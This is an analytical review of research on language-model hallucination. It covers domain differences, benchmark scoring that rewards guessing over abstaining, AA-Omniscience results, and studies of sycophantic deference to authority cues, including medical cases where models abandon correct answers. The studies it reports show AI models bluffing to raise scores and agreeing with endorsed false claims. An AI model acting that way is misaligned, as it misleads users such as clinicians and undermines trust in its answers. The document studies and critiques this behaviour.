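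Some of the largest reported differences between domains are probably differences in the form of the questions. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) measured hallucination rates of 93% for a domain labeled scientific, 74% for open questions and 2.5% for commonsense. It tested four small open models, each with between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on 50 questions per domain. Each rate is therefore based on 200 replies, and the 2.5% rate represents five errors.

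The scientific questions come from TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions that Sadi and colleagues also used, and many of them have little to do with science. They are open questions designed to cause errors, whereas the commonsense questions are multiple-choice and include the right answer among the options. Cherif's comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about whether models know more about everyday life than about science.

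Random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so having options is not enough to explain a rate of 2.5%. The commonsense questions must also have been easy for these models, or the scoring lenient. A fairer comparison would test scientific and everyday facts of similar difficulty in both question forms. If the gap between the two fields stayed the same when the form changed, form could not be its cause.

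### Differences within medicine

If the field determined the hallucination rate, topics within medicine should have similar rates. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues tested this indirectly in an audit of health advice, published in BMJ Open in April 2026. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), they tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. They asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five topics: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance.

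Two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 replies problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), as reported in HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, according to LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*.

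Rarity does not explain this order very well. People write about diets and fitness constantly, but much of it is unreliable. False statements in the training text seem a better explanation for nutrition, though there is plenty of misinformation about vaccines too. Health agencies also publish many clear answers about vaccines, and Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Either could have improved the answers about vaccines. Counting how often a topic appears would not distinguish topics on which most sources agree from those on which they contradict each other.

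Open-ended questions also drew far more highly problematic replies than closed ones, according to eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of 'Highly Problematic' Health Answers*. One closed question was "Do vitamin D supplements prevent cancer?", which a chatbot can answer with a simple no. Another question asked which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy for treating cancer. It is more open, but it also falsely assumes that such therapies exist. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking whether any alternative therapy is better than chemotherapy, which is a closed question without that assumption.

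CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains that Tiller and colleagues designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation or bad advice, so the figure of 49.6% does not estimate how often chatbots mislead ordinary users. If they happened to write more leading questions about stem cells than about vaccines, that could also explain part of the difference between the topics. "Problematic" is also a wider category than hallucination, because it includes replies that treat scientific and unscientific claims as equally supported, even if every statement in the reply is true.

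The chatbots rarely refused to answer. A model that answered only when it had good evidence might have done much better on stem cells, even with no more knowledge of the subject.

### When guessing pays

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a score but cannot lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess because developers train them to do well on these tests. They compare the models to students who bluff in an exam.

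A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points and an abstention earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), which is the confidence threshold for answering. With no penalty, the threshold is zero and any guess is worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point raises it to 50%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%. A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of about 0.003 points with no penalty and about −0.995 points with a penalty of 1.

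To set a threshold of *t*, a test designer can solve the same equation for the penalty, which gives *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 75% therefore requires a penalty of 3 points. Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give the penalty as 2 in their text, which would correspond to a threshold of 67%.

They propose adding the threshold and the penalty to the instructions of existing tests, which currently don't state how much a wrong answer matters. The same model could then answer more often when the penalty is small and abstain more often when it is large. Some human exams already work like this, including India's entrance exams for engineering and earlier versions of the American SAT.

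Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might give "I don't know" partial credit, though possibly less than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Such scoring gives developers an incentive to build models that guess rather than abstain, but finding out how much of the hallucination rate comes from this incentive would require training similar models under different scoring rules.

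A general incentive to guess cannot explain a gap between fields either. The model would have to guess more readily in one field than in another, which could happen if, for example, developers trained it to be careful with legal questions but not with history. Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions in each field. Of the other 40, it guesses at 36 in history and 12 in law, and all the guesses are wrong. Its hallucination rate over all questions would be 36% in history and 12% in law, although it can correctly answer the same number in both.

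### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience tests knowledge and readiness to answer together, across six domains. The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Jackson and colleagues score it by subtracting the number of wrong answers from right ones, dividing by the total number of questions and multiplying by 100. Partly correct answers and abstentions count as zero. Scores therefore run from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The models' instructions do not give the size of the penalty, so the models cannot work out this exact threshold from them.

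When Jackson and colleagues published the benchmark in 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave more correct answers.

Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with a second version in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 questions that it had made public, and added new ones. It also changed the model that grades the replies, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Gemini 4 Carbon leads in the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

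The table shows that models can get their scores in different ways. Its hallucination rate excludes questions the model answered correctly. Some figures are calculated from published ones, so they may be off by a few points because of rounding.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 0 | 64% |
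| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had far less knowledge than GPT-5 but scored higher because it abstained more. In the newer version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but also about four times as many wrong ones. Readiness to answer can therefore greatly change the number of false answers, even between models with similar knowledge.

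A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge either. Jackson and colleagues list a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, among later results on the first version. The model must have abstained or given a partial answer on nearly every question it could not answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

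The ranking of models changes with the domain. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. If legal questions were harder for every model to the same degree, the ranking would be the same in each domain. This suggests that training data or methods give each model its own strengths, though Jackson and colleagues do not identify the cause.

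These results do not show which domain has the most false answers. Artificial Analysis normalizes the scores within each domain in both versions, showing the best model in green and the worst in red, so green in law and green in health can represent quite different scores. The charts are useful for choosing a model for legal work, but not for comparing law with health. In the newest version, some models have hallucination rates low enough to limit how much their results can differ between domains. Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%, so it gives a false answer to fewer than 4% of all questions, though most of those answers could still be in one domain.

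Even the original scores would be hard to compare between domains. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions, then tested them on several models and kept the questions that were difficult enough. If this selection removed more easy questions from business than from law, it would have narrowed the gap between their scores. They also allowed legal questions to refer to particular sections of a statute, while in most other domains they avoided questions about the details of a particular source. A legal question may therefore require a rarer kind of fact than a health question, despite the similar format.

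### What would remain after matching

Zhong and colleagues came close to matching all three factors across disciplines. They asked the same question in each one, sampled evenly across citation levels and told the models to return only a list of names, which discouraged abstention. But all eight disciplines are sciences, and a model can name who wrote a chemistry paper without knowing any chemistry. The papers also differed in other ways, such as the number of authors, which averaged 5.0 in medicine and 2.2 in mathematics. The margin of error for a typical discipline at one citation level was about ±6.5 percentage points, so a small difference between two disciplines would be hard to detect.

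Jackson and colleagues included law and health and kept the format and instructions much the same, but they did not match questions by how often the facts appear in text. Fan and colleagues' smaller experiment, which found no clear effect of field, came closer to matching rarity but left out law and medicine. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Sadi and colleagues matched all three factors across general knowledge, law, medicine and science.

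Researchers could run such a test on a model whose training text is public, which would let them count how often each fact appears. They would match the questions across fields, state the same penalty for wrong answers in each field, and compare how often the model abstained and how often it was wrong. Rarity, question form and the scoring rule could not explain any gap that remained between fields on equally common facts.

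For simple facts, the remaining gap would probably be small. There is no obvious reason for the year of a statute to be harder to learn than the year of a battle if the training text mentions both equally often. A larger gap could remain for questions that require reasoning, such as applying a legal rule or deciding whether a drug caused a symptom, and for subjects where the text contains many false statements, because counting how often a fact appears does not show how often other passages contradict it.

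Matching domains on these factors would help find the cause of the difference, but it would make the test less like professional work. Lawyers often need obscure cases, and doctors often need details from a single guideline. If models hallucinate more in law mainly because legal work depends on rare facts, a lawyer will still get more false answers than someone using the model for a quiz.

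## The view that models defer to authority over what they know

On this view, a model gives more weight to the standing of an expert or a journal than to its own knowledge. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) links this deference to training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them, so models learn to agree.

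An increase in errors under an authority cue isn't enough to show that a model defers to authority over what it knows. The model must have known the right answer, because otherwise it had no knowledge to override. The cue's authority must also have caused the errors, since a model might adopt any answer the prompt suggests. Few experiments meet both conditions.

### False claims with invented citations

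Mao and colleagues built FalseCite from about 82,000 false claims. About 47,000 come from FEVER and concern popular culture, politics and history. The other 35,000 come from SciQ, where each science question has three wrong answers, which yield three false claims. They made the citations by combining 29 source names with 12 stock phrases.

They paired citations with claims either at random or by topic. For the topic matches, a program converted the claims and citations into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then gave each claim the closest citation. The table shows the share of replies the grader marked as hallucinations.

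| Model | No citation | Random citation | Matched citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.45% | 77.91% | 70.83% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.56% | 53.28% | 45.82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.97% | 63.62% | 61.00% |

Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B date from 2023 and GPT-4o-mini from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But the pattern is what the view predicts. GPT-4o-mini handled 76% of the false claims without hallucinating when they had no citation, but only 36% when they had a random one. It must have been able to handle many of the claims it got wrong when a citation was added. It also had the lowest baseline hallucination rate, so its rate had the most room to rise.

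For Mistral-7B, the 19-point increase understates the change. When the claims had citations, the grader was also unsure about more of the model's replies, and the share the grader marked as free of hallucination fell by 27 points.

One of the claims is that a Canadian filmmaker created Darth Vader. Without a citation, GPT-4o-mini replied that the creator was George Lucas, an American. When the prompt attributed the claim to analysts from the Associated Press, the model still named Lucas but said he was Canadian. Falcon-7B, in contrast, once corrected a false claim and attributed the correction to the cited source. Told that, according to the World Health Organization, Led Zeppelin were only a baseball team, it replied that according to the World Health Organization they were a rock band.

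The results for matched citations fit this view poorly. If models deferred to credible sources, they should be more likely to accept a medical claim that cites a medical journal than one that cites PopCulture.com, but random citations led to more hallucinations than matched ones in all three models. Mao and colleagues suggest that plausible citations work better on stronger models, because the gap was smallest for GPT-4o-mini, but random citations still had a slightly larger effect on that model. The presence of a citation seems to matter more than its credibility, though the grader may also have marked some replies as hallucinations because the citation was implausible.

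The published prompts also contain only a claim, with no question or request to check it, so a model may treat them as text to restate or continue. When GPT-4o-mini replied that, according to The Wall Street Journal, a Canadian filmmaker created Darth Vader, it was mostly repeating its prompt. A user might still believe the false statement, but it is weaker evidence of deference than a wrong answer to a direct question.

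### The rank of the endorser

In a January 2026 study, Mammen and colleagues tested 11 open models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from algebra problems, law exams and two sets of medical exams. Each question had nine versions. One had no endorsement, four had people of different ranks endorse the right answer, and four had the same people endorse a wrong answer.

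Besides the change in accuracy, they used two other measures. The robustness rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without the endorsement, whether or not that answer is right. The change in entropy shows whether the model became more or less certain. If the model gives option *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

If a model assigns 25% probability to each of four options, the entropy is 1.39. If it assigns 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others, the entropy is 0.17. A fall in entropy therefore means the probability is more concentrated, possibly on a wrong option.

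The next table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on MedQA, one of the medical exams, when someone endorsed a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B is a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1.

| Model | Accuracy without endorsement | First-year student | Third-year student | Chief resident | Board-certified physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 54.3% | −1.9 | −3.3 | −9.3 | −35.6 |
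| Gemma-2-9B | 62.3% | +2.4 | −0.6 | −3.8 | −22.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 52.3% | +18.1 | +15.2 | +9.4 | −6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 25.7% | +22.0 | +14.1 | +9.9 | −17.4 |

Accuracy falls in every row as the endorser's rank rises. Since only the title differs, this is good evidence that authority has an effect beyond that of suggesting an answer. The decline is uneven, with most of it occurring when the endorser is a physician. The largest losses were in law, where Gemma-3-12B's exam accuracy fell from 46.0% to 6.3% when a senior legal counsel endorsed a wrong answer.

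Endorsements of correct answers raised accuracy in much the same order. On MedQA, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 38.1 points when a physician endorsed the correct answer. The results table shows that it fell by 12.7 points when a first-year student did so, although Mammen and colleagues describe this effect as near zero.

The same model also became more certain when a physician misled it. Its entropy rose by 0.11 to 0.13 when a student or chief resident endorsed a wrong answer, but fell by 0.26 when a physician did. These figures cover all the questions, so part of the fall could come from questions it still got right. But its accuracy was only 18.7% when the physician misled it, so much of the added certainty was probably in wrong answers.

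Endorsing a wrong answer did not always lower accuracy. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 70.4% when a first-year student endorsed one. The model can't have learned any medicine from that hint. Its score without an endorsement probably understated what it knew, perhaps because the hint made it clearer that the model should pick a letter. If so, comparing endorsers of different ranks with each other is safer than comparing them with the baseline. Replacing the student with the physician lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy by 24.4 points.

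Higher-ranked sources also didn't always have a larger effect. In law, a third-year student's wrong answer lowered Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by 25.4 points and a law clerk's lowered it by 21.5, though Mammen and colleagues rank the clerk higher. For Llama-3.1-8B on algebra, the table lists identical changes in accuracy for right and wrong endorsements from three of the four ranks, which may be a mistake.

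Mammen and colleagues found lower robustness rates in algebra than in medicine. For example, Qwen-2.5-14B kept its original answer to 35% of algebra problems when a professor endorsed a wrong one, and to 47% of MedQA questions when a physician did. The researchers find this surprising, since algebra is the most objective of the subjects, and suggest that training may have made models more cautious about medicine.

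The difference between algebra and medicine may have a simpler explanation than deference, namely that the models knew little algebra. Without an endorsement, they solved between 18% and 36% of the algebra problems, and guessing among the five options in the sample problem would give 20%. When a model is mostly guessing, a small change to the prompt can move it from one wrong answer to another, and the robustness rate counts that as a change too.

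Mammen and colleagues collected the answers in a way that would have made the algebra harder. They read each answer directly from the probabilities the model gave to the letters, before it could write anything. This makes the results exactly repeatable, but it also kept the four reasoning models in the study from reasoning. Their losses were about as large as those of the other models. Mammen and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning gives little protection, but the experiment can't show that.

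### Where the answer changes inside the model

Two of the same researchers then looked for the point at which a model abandons the right answer. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on medical licensing questions. They gave the models hints attributed to a physician, a chief resident, a third-year student or a first-year student, and kept the hint's wrong answer the same for all four. With the physician's hint, accuracy was 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. Gemma switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 291 questions when the hint came from a chief resident, 117 when it came from a third-year student and 68 when it came from a first-year student.

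The physician's hint has a large effect whether these accuracies cover all the questions or only those that the models had answered correctly without a hint. Joswin and colleagues say they cover only the latter, which would make the flip rates 85%, 71% and 66%. But the baseline should then be 100%, and they report roughly 60%. If the accuracies cover all the questions instead, the hint turned at least 75% of Llama's right answers wrong and at least 43% of Gemma's.

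In the earlier study, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 31.3% of the MedQA questions correctly without a hint. Joswin and colleagues told the models to reply with only a letter, and measured a baseline of about 60%. They may have used a different version of the model, but the higher score fits the idea that some of the earlier baselines were too low.

To find where the answer changes, the researchers used the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which modifies the internal state from the layer before. The logit lens takes the state after each layer and converts it into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. This let the researchers track the probabilities of the right letter and the hinted letter layer by layer.

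Joswin and colleagues looked for the first layer after which the hinted letter stayed at least 5 percentage points ahead of the right one. This was layer 17 in Llama, layer 28 in Gemma and layer 29 in Qwen. In Gemma, the probabilities stayed close to those without a hint until layer 28, where the probability of the right letter fell sharply and that of the physician's letter rose sharply. When the hint was attributed to someone of lower rank, the hinted letter did not overtake the right one. The paper calls these layers late, but layer 17 is only just past the middle of Llama's 32 layers.

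Joswin and colleagues also trained classifiers, called probes, to identify the letter of the right answer from the model's internal state on prompts without hints, then tested them on prompts with a physician's wrong hint. The probes still worked when Gemma did not follow the hint, but when it did, their accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after the critical layer, below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the right answer instead of just keeping the model from expressing it.

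That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Gemma had correctly answered every question in the group where it followed the hint when the hint was absent. On those questions, the correct letter therefore matched the model's upcoming answer during the probe's training. A probe could have learned to detect that upcoming answer instead of the correct one, and it would then be wrong almost every time the hint changed the answer. The medical knowledge could still be present in another form.

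An example from Joswin and colleagues suggests that a model sometimes defers to authority over what it knows. The researchers gave Gemma a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and let it reason step by step. Gemma correctly worked out that bicarbonate would be low, both with and without a physician's wrong hint. But when given the hint, it then chose an option in which bicarbonate was high.

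In another case the reasoning itself changed. A newborn's diapers smelled of caramel, and without a hint Qwen correctly recognised maple syrup urine disease. When a physician endorsed an answer that fits phenylketonuria instead, Qwen claimed that the caramel smell was a sign of that disease. Joswin and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning only partly restores the right answer. They support this with selected cases and give no recovery rate, so it isn't clear how often reasoning helped.

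The two studies reach different conclusions about whether a model has a general internal signal for authority. Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal states when it read the same correct answers in an expert's style and in a high-school student's style. Subtracting the average difference made models less likely to follow a physician's wrong answer. Joswin and colleagues compared internal states with and without the physician's hint. Adding the difference for the same question switched 63% to 82% of answers to the hinted letter, but adding the average over all questions did no better than adding a random one. They conclude that the signal is specific to each question. The results may differ because the studies intervened at different layers and derived their signals differently.

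Joswin and colleagues also discuss a result that counts against the view. Keyu Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that describing the user as more or less expert changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. Users in that experiment described their own skill, often in a subject unrelated to the question. Saying "I am advanced in statistics" before a biology question is a weak credential that anyone can claim. Joswin and colleagues used recognised medical titles on medical questions, attributed the opinion to a third person and put it after the question. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ. Models may therefore defer to titles only when the titles are relevant and belong to someone other than the user.

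### Several experts and the position of the claim

Nguyen and colleagues separated an expert's credentials from the expert's claim. They tested five models with about 8 billion parameters on 285 exam questions from 57 subjects. The prompt included a short biography of an invented scholar, such as a professor at Stanford, and a sentence stating that a wrong option was correct. Some prompts had two scholars who agreed. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model chose the scholars' wrong answer.

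| Model | One expert, claim earlier | One expert, claim last | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.0-8B | 33.7% | 36.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct | 66.8% | 76.4% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 60.4% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.5% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 63.4% | 70.5% |

Every prompt included at least one expert, so some of these answers are errors that the models would have made anyway, but there is a limit to how many. Each question appeared three times, once with each wrong option endorsed. A model that ignored the experts and answered wrongly would agree with them in one of the three versions. If its accuracy is *a*, it would therefore choose the endorsed answer in (1 − *a*)/3 of the prompts, or at most 33.3%. All the rates in the table are higher than this, though Llama-3.0-8B's are only slightly higher with one expert.

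The instruct models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, chose the endorsed answer far more often than the base models did. This fits the idea that this training encourages deference, but the instruct models may simply be better at picking up information from a prompt.

Adding a second expert raised the rate by 5 to 25 points compared with one expert whose claim came last. Moving the same claim to the end of the prompt raised the rate by 3 to 10 points. Nguyen and colleagues describe the earlier position both as before the question and as between the question and the biography. Either way, models gave the claim more weight when it came just before they had to answer, even though its position gave them no better reason to trust the expert.

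Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the model's choice. In four of the five models, the expert's claim accounted for a larger share of the influence, and the biography a smaller share, when the model followed the expert than when it resisted. This suggests that models respond more to a firm statement of the answer than to the credentials behind it. But the claim itself included the words "renowned authority in the latest research", so it also conveyed authority. Attributing the same claim to a stranger with no credentials would help separate the effect of the statement from that of the credentials.

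They then used the most influential words to build an adjustment to the models' internal states. It lowered the rate at which Llama-3.0-8B-Instruct chose the endorsed answer from 96.1% to 25.1%, and several other results were also near 25%. A model that guessed at random would choose the endorsed answer 25% of the time, while one that ignored the experts and answered 65% of the questions correctly would choose it only about 12% of the time. The adjustment may therefore have reduced the models' ability to answer questions as well as their deference. Measuring their accuracy afterwards would show whether it did.

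### Invented details in clinical cases

A prompt can also mislead a model when no expert endorses its claims. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short clinical cases and planted one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease in each. Physicians checked the cases, and six models then responded to them. A reply counted as a hallucination if the model accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it.

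The models did this in 50% to 82% of cases. GPT-4o did best and a small DeepSeek model worst, according to Medical Economics (2025). With a warning prompt intended to reduce such errors, the average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's fell from 53% to 23%.

These are false premises rather than authority cues, although a clinical record has some authority of its own. Medicine has many obscure tests, so a model may also accept an invented one because it can't tell that it is invented, in which case it isn't deferring to authority over what it knows. The warning helps separate these explanations because it contains no medical facts, so the model could probably already have avoided the errors that the warning prevented. For GPT-4o, the warning prevented more than half of the errors. However, it could make a model doubt real but rare tests. Cases with such tests would show how much of the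 improvement comes from better judgment and how much from general suspicion.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, tested GPT-5. Its hallucination rate was 65% without a warning and 7.67% with one, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the study. If those figures are right, GPT-5 accepted invented details more often than GPT-4o by default but rarely did so after a warning. It could apparently recognise most of them but accepted them anyway, which is close to what the view describes.

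Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* that such rates count every unsupported detail equally. A clinician who acts on an invented treatment protocol could do far more harm than one who relies on an invented citation.

A larger study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, added explicit endorsements. It covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The prompts contained false medical information in hospital discharge notes, invented cases or social media posts. The researchers justified the false statements with ten kinds of faulty argument, most of which made the models less likely to accept the statements. Heise's *Medical False Statements* reports that saying many people supported a statement lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage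 points on average. An endorsement from an experienced senior clinician raised acceptance.

The contrast suggests that models don't simply agree with any endorsement. But the comparison with the neutral prompt is less clear, because the prompts in Science-Based Medicine's examples also differ in what they ask. The neutral prompt asks the model to look for incorrect information, while the one with the senior clinician asks whether the statement is correct. A model may find more errors when told to look for them, whoever endorses the statement.

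The models also accepted false information more often in discharge notes than in social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). The notes' professional tone may have made them seem more authoritative. But the false statements in the notes may also have been harder to spot, because a familiar internet myth is easier to recognise than a wrong recommendation in an otherwise ordinary hospital record.

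### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old, and size seems to help. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models in the Lancet study tended to accept less misinformation, with some exceptions. Larger models still show the effect, though. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 in March 2026. Although newer models have since replaced several of these, the tested models are much closer to the current frontier than models with 8 billion parameters.

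One study gave models 200 diagnostic cases from dental radiology, half with an image and half in text only, and asked for the most likely diagnosis in the model's own words. Each case had a neutral version, a version that suggested a plausible wrong diagnosis, and a version in which a radiologist endorsed the same wrong diagnosis. The models' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% on the neutral version and from 28.5% to 44.0% on the version with the radiologist's endorsement.

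Both versions suggested the same wrong diagnosis, so the experiment can separate the effect of the authority from the effect of the suggestion. The odds that a model would accept the diagnosis were 2.92 times higher when it came from the radiologist. At that ratio, a model that accepted 30% of the unattributed suggestions would accept about 56% of the radiologist's. Some of the difference may come from the wording, since the unattributed version said only that the finding "is thought to be associated with" the diagnosis, while the other said that the radiologist "has stated" an opinion. Even so, this is probably the best evidence that authority still affects large commercial models.

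Geduk and colleagues used each service's standard mode, with extra reasoning switched off. A model that reasons at length might detect that the image contradicts the radiologist's diagnosis, or it might construct a justification for that diagnosis, as Qwen did with the smell of caramel. They also asked each question only once per version, so the results don't show how much a model's answers vary by chance.

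The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. With the radiologist's endorsement, their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong diagnoses, so a dentist could not have used the ratings to tell when a model had followed a mistaken colleague.

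## The view that models weigh a source as evidence and sometimes grow more careful

A model that answers from memory usually can't check a claim in its prompt. If its own answer is uncertain and the prompt attributes a different one to a source that is usually right, the model has good reason to move towards that source's answer. On this view, an authority cue is evidence, and following it need not be a fault even when the source turns out to be wrong. A doubtful source might also make a model more careful than no source would.

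### How far a source should move a model

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the move. Suppose a question has two options and a model is 70% sure of A, which leaves 30% for B. A source that is right 90% of the time then says B. The source would say B 90% of the time if B were correct, but only 10% of the time if A were correct. Its statement is therefore nine times as likely if B is correct, and the model should multiply its odds on B by nine:

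(30/70) × (90/10) ≈ 3.86

Odds of 3.86 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 79%, so the model should switch to B. B will still be wrong in about one in five of these cases. A researcher who looks only at the cases where B is wrong will record a hallucination every time, although the switch was reasonable. Most experiments on misleading cues include only cases of this kind, because the researchers choose false answers for the source to endorse and do not tell the model.

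The next table gives the probability the model should put on B after hearing the source say B.

| Initial confidence in A | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 30% | 79% |
| 90% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1% | 8% |

With two options, a model should switch to a source's answer only if the source's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer. A source that is right half the time provides no information, and one that is right 20% of the time is evidence against whatever it says. But with ten options and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a source that is right 20% of the time does better than chance, and the model should multiply its odds on the source's answer by 2.25.

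Mammen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the endorser's rank rose. This fits both deference and updating, since a physician is more likely than a student to be right about medicine. Other comparisons can separate the two. A model that weighs evidence should follow a source less often when it is more confident in its own answer, when the claim is implausible or when the source has a poor record. Repeating the same source should make no difference. A model that defers should follow a title more or less regardless of its own confidence and the source's record.

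### Varying the source, its record and the channel

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They kept the questions that the models answered correctly with no claim in the prompt, then added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. Another model chose this option as the most plausible wrong answer, which made the endorsement harder to dismiss.

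They first varied the source, which was either the user, another person with no credentials, an expert, a reference work such as a textbook, or several independent sources that agreed. All of these influenced the models, and the credible sources did so far more often than the user. The user had somewhat more influence than another person without credentials.

In the next test, the source had no title, only a record of being right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed the source more often when its record was better. This is better evidence that they weigh the source as evidence than an effect of rank would be, because a percentage has no social standing for a model to defer to.

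The researchers also varied how the wrong answer reached the model. In one version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong answer. In another, the user said the tool had returned it. The tool's own result was among the strongest influences, but the user's report swayed most models nearly as much. A careful reasoner would probably discount the report more, since a user can misread a result or make one up.

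When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source, often by a large margin. In some prompts, Shapira and colleagues also told the models that only a private grader would see the answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect as when the user would see the answer. A side task tested whether the models could use this information, by making the best choice depend on whether the user would receive the reply. The result makes it less likely that the models were seeking the user's approval in the moment. But a model could still have learned in training to agree with the user, and do so even when the user won't see the answer.

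In a further comparison, half of the questions were ones the models had initially got wrong, and for these the claim now supported the right answer. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a reliable source's answer 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Opus 5. Since the other half of the claims were false, Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the reliable source's false claims, so it barely distinguished them from the true ones. Opus 5 must have rejected at least 46% of the source's correct claims. It may have been good at spotting the false ones, but we can't tell from the averages.

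Instructions meant to stop models from agreeing with the user had a similar drawback. They also made models less likely to accept answers from reliable sources, even though they mentioned only the user.

Shapira and colleagues could measure the size of the updates more precisely in two small open models, because their probabilities are available. They used log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability. On this scale, a given source should cause the same shift no matter how sure the model was beforehand. Llama-3.1-8B came close to this, with a reliable source raising the log-odds of the answer it gave by 6.14 when the model was initially wrong and the source right, and by 6.49 in the reverse case.

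But both shifts are much too large. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time justifies a shift of about 3.3, if its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options. A user's unsupported belief in a wrong answer shifted Llama by 5.59, which would be appropriate if the user were right about 99% of the time. Llama's probabilities may be too extreme, which would inflate both shifts, but that wouldn't explain why an unsupported opinion had nearly as much effect as a reliable source.

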